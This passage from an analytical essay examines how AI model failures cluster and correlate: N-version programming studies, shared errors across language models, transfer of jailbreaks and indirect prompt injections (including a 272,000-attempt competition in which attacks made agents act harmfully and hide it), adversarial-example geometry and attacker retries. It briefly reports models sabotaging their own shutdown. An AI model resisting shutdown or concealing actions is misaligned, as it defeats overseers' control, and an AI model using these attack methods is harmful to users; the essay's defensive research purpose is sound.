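But failures can be concentrated on a few inputs even when the score is high. Suppose a model C fails 10% of the time on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Its error rate is one in a thousand, like those of A and B. Its most common answer to each input is right, so it has the same error-incoherence as A. A tester who reruns a failed input will see the model succeed nine times out of ten and may well dismiss the failure as a fluke. To find the pattern, the tester has to compare the failed inputs, as Kim and colleagues did when they traced errors to particular numbers.

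The extra-bus error that Vendrow and colleagues found may have been of this kind. Graham and colleagues discuss a clearer case, in which Schlatter and colleagues told models to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that this largely stopped once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. The original instructions could be read in two ways, and the model seems to have read them differently in different runs. The outcome varied, but it depended on this ambiguity, which is a recognisable feature of the input.

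Ambiguity may explain much of the variance that researchers measure. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to have only one reasonable reading and asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times. The models never contradicted themselves on 71% to 94% of the questions, but 20 runs can't rule out rarer contradictions.

### An attacker who can retry

Sohl-Dickstein argued that the nearly unbiased model in RobertM's example would be much safer than one with consistent errors, because if it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would change from one run to the next. His argument is reasonable for a harmful plan that a model would have to keep up over many steps or across many copies of itself. It is much less reassuring about an attacker, who may need only one bad output and can discard the rest.

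Someone who sends random inputs to model C needs 693 tries for a 50% chance of causing a failure, the same as with A, but someone who knows which 1% of inputs are weak needs only seven. The variance makes the result of each attempt uncertain, but it provides little protection if attempts take little effort and the attacker can tell when one has worked. It helps if the attacker gets only one try or if a failed attempt raises an alarm.

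The operator can also run the model several times on the same input and take the majority answer. A vote among three answers would cut C's failure rate on its weak inputs from 10% to 2.8%, and a vote among 15 would cut it to about one in 30,000. To get past a large vote, an attacker would have to find inputs on which the model fails more than half the time. Voting only works if the system can compare several answers before it acts on any of them, so it can't prevent the damage when an agent sends an email or deletes a file on its first run.

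## Do different models share the same failures?

If a model's rare failures were accidents of its own training, other models would fail on different inputs. Operators could then catch most errors by checking answers against a second model, and an attack developed on one model would seldom work on another. But if models fail on the same inputs, a second model adds little protection, and an attacker can use the same attack against many systems.

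Whether failures are shared is a different question from whether they are random. Model B always fails on the same thousandth of its inputs, but every other model might fail on those inputs too, or none might.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one in a thousand inputs, the majority answer is wrong about 3 times in a million, the same rate as for three runs of model A. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed.

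### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for the same task, deciding from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on a million more.

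Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, then given their individual error rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed on almost exactly the same inputs. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on every one of those inputs too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

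Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of their code differed, but the first program failed every time the second did.

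The specification does not seem to have caused the common faults. Knight and Leveson had revised it after an earlier experiment, and they found no ambiguity behind these faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that testing may remove unusual mistakes first and leave common misconceptions behind. In that case, the faults remaining in well-tested programs would be the most likely to be shared. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike.

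The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. But a partial replication by the software researcher Les Hatton, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), also failed to find independence.

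### Why separate work doesn't give separate failures

A year before the full results appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why programs written in isolation should be expected to fail together. They defined θ(x) as the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a task that would fail on input x. Inputs that are easy to get wrong have a high θ(x).

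A program picked at random fails on input x with probability θ(x). A second program, picked separately, has the same chance, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives the chance that both programs fail on an input drawn from ordinary use. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, so

chance that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

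The first term is the chance that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So even programs written by separate teams with no contact will fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

The second term can be far larger than the first. Suppose the average program fails on 0.1% of inputs, and all the failures fall within 1% of inputs, where θ(x) is 10%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one in a million inputs (0.001²). They actually both fail on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1²), which is 100 times as often. If one program has just failed, the other has a 10% chance of failing on the same input, rather than 0.1%.

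With these numbers, a vote among three programs fails about 2.8 times in 10,000. That is nearly a hundred times the rate expected if the programs failed independently, but still lower than the single program's 10 in 10,000. Hatton similarly concluded that N-version programming could still be worthwhile without independence. But voting makes matters worse on any input that most of the programs get wrong.

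Model C from the previous section fails in exactly this pattern, so the same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one model. For two models from different developers, the inputs that are hard for each may differ, so the extra term becomes the covariance between their failure probabilities across inputs. This covariance is close to zero if the inputs that are hard for one model are about as hard as usual for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier.

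Testing can't easily show that two systems fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a trillion. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low would take 3 trillion tests without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software requires.

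### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) looked for shared mistakes in several hundred models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, as did models with the same underlying architecture.

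More accurate models also agreed with each other more, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. When one model marked another's answers, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it counted their shared mistakes as correct.

These figures describe which wrong answer two models give when both fail. They don't show how often both fail on the same question, which matters more to an operator who wants to use one model as a backup for another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote among all 15 got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%.

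Part of that gap arises because the weaker models could outvote the best one. But the models' average accuracy was about 75%, and 15 models with that accuracy and independent errors would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. The majority vote was only 84.3% accurate, so their failures must have overlapped heavily. At least one model answered correctly on all but five questions.

Ordinary mistakes don't always overlap this much. In Tan and colleagues' study, the large Llama model repeated fewer than a tenth of Qwen's self-consistent errors. This may be partly because the test counted only errors that recurred across many samples.

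### Questions that defeat every model

Comparing models in pairs can also hide the most serious overlap. Suppose that every model fails on the same 1% of questions, and that each fails independently on 10% of the rest. Two models then fail together on about 2% of questions, which doesn't look alarming. But ten of these models would still fail together on about 1%, whereas ten fully independent models with the same error rates would fail together on fewer than one question in a billion.

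In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers fail on the same problems. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The observed and predicted rates matched for pools of two models, but the gap grew as Chen added more, as would happen if a small set of problems were hard for every model. A system that picks one of the models' answers cannot solve a problem that every model fails.

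The 5.2% figure is probably too high. Chen's best model scored only 83.6% on these problems, but Althoubi's four reasoning models got 95% to 96% right on the full set, so some of the 17 joint failures may come from how the study collected or marked answers. Chen had already replaced an earlier marking program that misjudged long answers. Because there were only 17 joint failures, the confidence interval is also wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and it doesn't account for errors in collecting or marking answers.

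Models also shared failures in programming, the subject of the original N-version experiments. Chen tested 18 models on 63 difficult problems, and all 18 failed on the same five. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that research on AI-written programs has mostly measured whether they are correct and how varied they are, not whether they fail on the same inputs.

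Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that models share. On 130 of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen asked 79 of those questions again without the answer options, every model failed the same 10. With four options, at least one of 52 models will usually pick the right answer by luck. If they all guessed blindly, the chance that every model would miss a given question is about 3 in 10 million.

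### Wrong answer keys and tempting options

Faulty answer keys can also make models look as if they share a failure, since every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong for the same answer. The effect grows with accuracy. If 3% of a test's questions have wrong keys, those questions are only a tenth of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 70%, but they could be half for a model that scores 94%. This would produce the pattern Kim, Garg and colleagues found, in which better models agree more when they err, and they didn't rule it out as a partial explanation.

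All 15 models missed the same five questions on the Colombian test, but the causes were mixed. One question required a document that the models hadn't been given, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models chose a specific option that looked plausible. That tendency is a genuine shared weakness, and someone who knew about it could write more questions that exploit it.

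Models may also agree because they share habits unrelated to the questions' content. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that two GPT-4.1 models picked option D much less often than the other options, even after the options were shuffled. If two models both avoid D, their wrong answers will match more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

Ding accounted for models' preferences for particular answer letters when comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. The test shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, which kept its overall letter preferences the same. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10, about twice as many as the shuffled answers produced. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar result. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer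 on 6 of the 12 questions they both failed, which could be chance. Letter preferences therefore explain some of the agreement but probably not all of it. All four models failed on six of the questions, including at least one that looks mislabelled.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) showed how to prove, without an answer key, that models share some errors. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one, and two models that each accept both share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were.

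The 15 models in this study were much less reliable than near-perfect models, so the percentages matter less than the fact that wrong answer keys can't explain them. Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether pairing models from different families helped. They mostly used simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

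The models' error rates make these results less surprising. If one model errs on 10% of claims and another on 5%, both will err on 0.5% of claims if their errors are independent, and on 5% if their errors overlap completely. How often both err depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors, so a very accurate second model can be a better check than a less accurate one from another family.

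### Attacks that carry over

If models share failures, an attacker with full access to one model can develop an attack there and then try it on another they can't inspect. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave an influential explanation of why this works for image classifiers. They altered images almost invisibly so that a classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat. Then they labelled the altered images with the mistaken class and trained a new classifier on them. To a person, the training set was full of wrong labels, but the new classifier still did well on ordinary photographs.

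The alterations must therefore have contained real evidence for the mistaken class, in patterns that people don't notice. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so an alteration that causes an error in one model will often cause an error in another.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) reported a similar effect in chatbots. Jailbreaks developed on open models were tried on closed ones, and they worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 but on only about 2% of requests to Claude 2. Research on transfer has continued to find large differences of this kind.

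Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what determines whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

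The average of the ten scores measured the jailbreak's strength on that model. The highest of the ten determined whether the jailbreak counted as successful, which is a lenient standard because one good result is enough.

To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and prompts that it treats as alike have lists that lie close together. For each prompt, Angell and colleagues found the 100 others whose representations were nearest to it in one model, did the same in a second model, and compared the two sets:

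similarity = neighbours found in both models / neighbours found in either

If the two models share 50 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or one third. The prompts are harmless, so the measure doesn't depend on how either model refuses dangerous requests.

Jailbreaks that were stronger on one model were more likely to succeed on another, and strength predicted this better when the two models were similar. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Transfer here means how well one model's weak spots predict another's, not the share of attacks that succeed.

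### Making models more alike

This correlation could have other causes. For example, similar models might have had similar safety training, and that might be why the same jailbreaks work on them. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve them, but never on the other model's responses to harmful requests.

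Similarity rose in all three pairs. In one pair it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the average prompt went from about 44 shared neighbours to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, including both existing jailbreaks and new ones that Angell and colleagues developed on the student.

The result is good evidence that shared weaknesses come partly from how models represent ordinary language, not only from gaps in their safety training. But another explanation is possible. Training on refusals may have made the students harder to jailbreak, so that only the strongest jailbreaks still counted as strong, and those tend to transfer anyway. Training another student on an unrelated model's answers would help distinguish the two explanations. Similarity also rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed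 a different pattern, so similarity at one point inside a model can't fully explain transfer.

### A competition with 272,000 attacks

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, provide the largest body of evidence on transfer between commercial models. They ran a public competition in which 464 people attempted indirect prompt injections against AI agents built on 13 models, including the leading ones of late 2025. An attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user.

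Participants made about 272,000 attempts to break the models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed, with the success rate per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates don't estimate the risk in ordinary use. The participants could see the whole conversation they were inserting the attack into and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would often know neither. The participants could also concentrate on whichever models and scenarios they liked.

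Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks, which also became a benchmark, on all 13 models and two others. How often the attacks worked on other models depended strongly on which model they had originally broken.

| Model the attacks had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
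| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The top row shows attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on Opus, they often failed, and they succeeded on some other models about as often as they did on Opus. The percentages are rough because there were only 44 of these attacks.

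Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Some attacks may also simply be stronger than others, so one that beats the most resistant model can usually beat the rest. Strength can't be the whole explanation, since at least one model resisted more than half of the attacks that had broken Opus.

A few attacks could be reused very widely. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is clear evidence that models from several developers share a failure region. However, participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, which probably made transfer look more common than it would be for attacks developed separately.

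### Failures peculiar to one model

Many attacks that work on one model fail on others. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found that the most transferable attack it compared worked on other models only about 43% of the time on average. Angell and colleagues describe transfer as inconsistent and hard to predict, especially for models with extensive safety training. They cite one study that failed to find image-based jailbreaks that transferred between models.

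Two models can fail on different prompts even if their developers train them identically. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares 150 models, many of which differ only in random choices made during training. Among 12 of them, average vulnerability to adversarial prompts ranged only from 0.46 to 0.51. Each model was also consistently vulnerable to the same prompts, with a reliability of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But across all 150 models, the correlation between each model's vulnerabilities and those of a released model averaged only 0.64, so chance in training had a substantial effect on which prompts worked.

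These failures are accidental in one sense, because training with a different random seed would have moved some of them to other inputs. But they are systematic by the definition used here, because they recur on the same input once training has finished. An attacker who can query the target directly doesn't need other models to share its failures. Lack of transfer mainly protects a model from attackers who must prepare their attack on a different model.

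It also limits how much retraining helps a developer. A new version may resist the prompts that broke the old one but be just as vulnerable on average, with weak spots in new places. An operator can use a second model to catch failures peculiar to the first, provided that the attacker can't search for inputs on which both fail.

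## Why can a rare error lie close to almost every input?

The difficulty of finding a failure depends partly on how far the nearest one is from the input the attacker starts with. The best evidence on this comes from image classifiers, which Ilyas and colleagues fooled with adversarial examples, pictures altered almost invisibly. An attacker can alter most pictures so that a classifier mislabels them, even when it labels nearly all unaltered pictures correctly.

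A 224 by 224 colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, each usually between 0 and 1. It can therefore be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. A classifier's error set is all the pictures it gets wrong. This set can take up a tiny share of the space and still lie close to almost every picture.

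### Errors in random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that nearby errors follow from the ordinary mistakes classifiers make on noisy pictures. Suppose someone makes noisy copies of a picture by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each pixel value, and the classifier gets a share m of the copies wrong. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the original picture.

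Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part is a single normal draw with standard deviation s, however many dimensions the picture has. A copy fails when this draw exceeds d, so

d = s · Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − m) is the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations that a normal draw exceeds with probability m. The noise as a whole is much longer, because every one of the n numbers contributes to its length. It typically measures s√n, or 388s for a 224 by 224 colour picture.

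| Failure rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | How many times further away a typical noisy copy is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33s | 167 |
| 0.1% | 3.09s | 126 |
| One in a million | 4.75s | 82 |

Cutting the failure rate ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance to the nearest error, which was already very close. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32 by 32 pictures, a 1% failure rate with s = 0.1 means the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. Spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers in a picture, that distance changes each number by about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

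Real boundaries aren't perfectly flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of copies failed and then searched for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction. In one example, with s = 0.08, a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is 0.246 from the original photograph, and they found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was 31.4 away.

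For about 40% of the test pictures, one model failed on at least one noisy copy in a thousand, even though its training had included noise. By the formula, if a model fails on one noisy copy of a picture in a million instead of one in a thousand, the nearest error is only one and a half times as far from the picture.

The formula uses the failure rate on noisy pictures, which can be far higher than the rate on ordinary ones. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 95% of clean test pictures correctly. Another model, trained on pictures with noise of s = 0.15, classified only 77.5% of new pictures correctly at the same noise level.

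### Errors of any shape

A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption of a flat boundary, but it applies to the noisy copies instead of the original picture. If a share m of the copies fail, and m is less than half, then for an error set of any shape

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ s · Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

At least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. For a given failure rate, a flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible. A fuller version of the theorem covers nearly all the copies. If one copy in a million fails, at least 99% of the copies lie within 7.08s of an error, although the noise that produced them is 388s long.

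Ford and colleagues found that five models were close to this limit. Developers could push these models' errors much further from noisy pictures only by getting the models to make fewer mistakes on such pictures.

The theorem doesn't guarantee an error near the original. A classifier could fail only on the 1% of copies with the longest noise. Its nearest errors would then be about 390s from the original, but only about 1.6s from a typical noisy copy. For clean pictures, the argument therefore rests on the measurements, and Ford and colleagues found an exception. A model trained to resist small alterations to MNIST's handwritten digits got only 78.2% of noisy digits right, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model.

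Nor does the theorem show that anyone can find the nearby errors. It proves only that they exist.

### Twenty million tests without an error

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known as *Adversarial Spheres*), studied a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. They drew points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a neural network on 50 million points to identify which sphere each point came from.

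The network made no errors on 20 million new points, so by the 3/n rule its error rate was probably below 1.5 in 10 million. But a guided search along the inner sphere found errors an average of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model that gets a share m of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, this limit is 0.10, and networks of three different designs came close to it. The underlying effect is called concentration of measure. In a high-dimensional space of this kind, nearly every point is close to any set that takes up even a small fixed share of the volume.

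The geometry of the spheres puts any errors close to most inputs, but a model can still avoid making errors. A simpler network, trained on a million points, had an estimated error rate of about one in 10²⁰, too low for any feasible random test to reveal a failure, but it still had adversarial examples. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution and had none. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method can produce a nearly perfect, attack-resistant classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

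### Random noise and steered noise

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already shown for simple classifiers that resistance to random noise and resistance to chosen alterations are different properties. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how unlikely random noise is to find a nearby error. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε and someone adds a random alteration of length up to δ, then

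chance of crossing the boundary ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a 224 by 224 colour picture, the chance is less than one in 10³²⁸ even if δ is ten times ε.

Sutton and colleagues then tested ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and found a small adversarial alteration for 94.2% of pictures. They also tried 2,000 random alterations on each of those pictures, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one, and the model misclassified only 2.5% of the pictures under any of them. That is still far more than the formula allows, so either the real boundaries curve or the attack missed some closer errors.

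Steered changes work much better than random ones because random changes mostly cancel out. If all n numbers in a picture matter equally, the combined effect of small random changes grows in proportion to √n, while the effect of changes of the same size that all push towards the boundary grows in proportion to n. For 150,528 numbers, a steered change has 388 times the effect of a typical random change of equal length. An attacker with full access to a classifier can calculate which way to push each number from the model's gradient, which measures how a small change in each number affects the error.

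Such a classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it sees the same picture. It looks like model A to a tester who adds fresh noise on every run, because the noise gives it a different picture each time. Where the boundary is nearly flat, the pictures just beyond it fail too, so these failures are systematic and belong to a failure region, even though the noise reaches them at random.

An alteration that works on one picture may also work on others. Sutton and colleagues studied a mathematical model with two classes and a flat boundary. They proved that, with enough dimensions, an alteration that pushes one input well past the boundary will almost certainly do the same to another input of the same class.

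### Do real pictures follow the geometry?

The limit for spheres is loose for real pictures. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary error set that covered 1% of MNIST digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore have allowed errors about five times as far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, also concludes that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, partly because real pictures aren't spread evenly over a sphere.

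Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, provide the clearest evidence against the idea that adversarial errors are just ordinary mistakes that happen to lie close to an input. They asked whether the misclassified images are natural pictures, the kind a classifier is meant to handle, or lie outside that set. Nobody can define the set exactly for photographs, so they used computer-drawn curves. They trained a classifier on 66 million drawings, each 60 by 60 pixels, to detect whether a curve crossed itself.

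One attack on the classifier changed individual pixels by a total distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see. The other changed only the shape of the curve, so the result was always another natural drawing, and the right answer was recalculated after each change.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered drawings | 98.75% |
| Attack on the pixels | 12.86% |
| Attack on the curve, at its most effective strength | 94.8% |
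| Attack on the pixels, after training with noise | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to natural drawings removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors. Those that remained tended to involve harder curves, whereas the pixel attack worked on both easy and hard ones. Most of the classifier's ordinary mistakes were also borderline cases, with 53% extremely close to the point where the right answer changes, compared with 6% of all drawings.

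These results are consistent with the argument about noise, because noisy drawings aren't natural drawings either. Training with noise made the classifier much more resistant to the pixel attack, as that argument predicts. But the improvement may not carry over fully to larger pictures. At 120 by 120 pixels, an attack of the same strength per pixel cut the noise-trained model's accuracy to 88.52%, and Kindermans and Staats note that noise training had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The restriction to natural inputs protects a system only if attackers can't submit anything else, and someone who can upload an image file can usually change its pixels freely.

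Ilyas and colleagues think the alterations contain real but fragile evidence for the wrong label. Their view is compatible with both findings because it is about which directions lead to an error, while the noise argument is about how far away the error is.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a newer geometric explanation. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a class such as "cat". Repeating this gave them a sample of everything the classifier would accept as a cat. They measured how many directions the sample varied in with the participation ratio:

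(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. If a sample varies equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier assigned to one class, but about 10 for real pictures of one class. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so a small change to a picture of a truck can make the classifier label it "cat".

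Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with narrower sets would resist attacks better, and found this pattern across 18 networks. But their samples began as random noise, which varies in every direction. The high ratio may therefore be largely another measure of how close a confident error lies to almost any starting point, rather than an explanation of why training leaves it there.

### From pixels to words

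The geometry applies only partly to language models. A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to it. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that only a small fraction of token swaps have a negligible effect on the output.

A weaker version of the concentration argument applies to sequences. If someone draws N tokens independently and a share m of the sequences cause a failure, McDiarmid's inequality implies that sequences are on average at most √(N ln(1/m)/2) token changes from a failure. With m = 0.001, that is about 19 changes in a 100-token sequence, or 186 in a 10,000-token sequence. The bound is weak for short prompts, and it assumes independent tokens, which real text is far from having.

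Experiments also suggest that the gap between random and steered changes is smaller in text than in pictures. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 5% of the tokens in text passages given to six models. Random replacements changed about 18% of the text the models then wrote, while steered replacements at the same positions changed 24% to 26%. Steering had more effect in every model, but the difference was modest. The models were small and mostly old, and a changed continuation isn't necessarily a failure.

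Failures in text don't seem to lie especially close to ordinary prompts either. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) finds that the paraphrase a model handles worst tends to be further from the original question, in the model's internal representation, than paraphrases typically are from one another. Current searches may also be unable to find some failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) finds that searching for inputs that cause a rare output gave better estimates of its probability than random sampling did. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that for the rarest outputs, such a search often finds no triggering input.

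The effects of noise on a language model may also be of little use to an attacker. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), strong internal noise stopped the models from refusing, but they produced broken or off-topic text instead of harmful answers.

An operator can also use noise to defend a classifier, by having it label many noisy copies of a picture and taking the majority vote. If 99% of all possible noisy copies would get the right label, no alteration shorter than 2.33s can change the outcome. This safe distance comes from the same formula as the short distance from a picture to an error.

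Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, calculated similar guarantees for text by replacing tokens at random. For a GPT-4o safety filter, the guarantee covered only about two changed tokens on average. In their tests, attacks on randomised defences often failed, but the researchers warn that noise can hide errors from an attacker's search without removing them.

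*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) shows why guarantees for text are so limited. It analyses a defence that gives the model only a random selection of the tokens in a prompt. If an attacker changes two tokens out of 100, a selection of ten excludes both changes 81% of the time, but a selection of 50 excludes both only 25% of the time. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the model receives too little of the prompt to answer well.

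Text can't be changed in very small steps as a picture can, but this gives language models limited protection, because a chatbot user can type a completely different prompt, while an altered picture has to stay close to the original to escape notice. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) found that meaningless strings, to which the models assigned extremely low probability, could trigger harmful output, though these strings were harder to find than conventional jailbreaks. A low failure rate under random changes therefore doesn't protect a model from someone who can choose the changes. The evidence is clearest for pictures, where errors that random noise causes only occasionally, and with no visible pattern, can be easy to find for anyone who controls the input.

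## What happens to a tiny failure rate over many attempts?

An attacker who can't find a weak input may simply keep trying. Suppose every attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Usually p differs from one request to the next. The share of requests that an attacker breaks within k attempts each is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all the requests. Beyond the first attempt, this average lies below the curve for a single p with the same mean, μ. With two attempts, the shortfall is exactly the variance of p:

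share broken within two attempts = 1 − (1 − μ)² − variance of p

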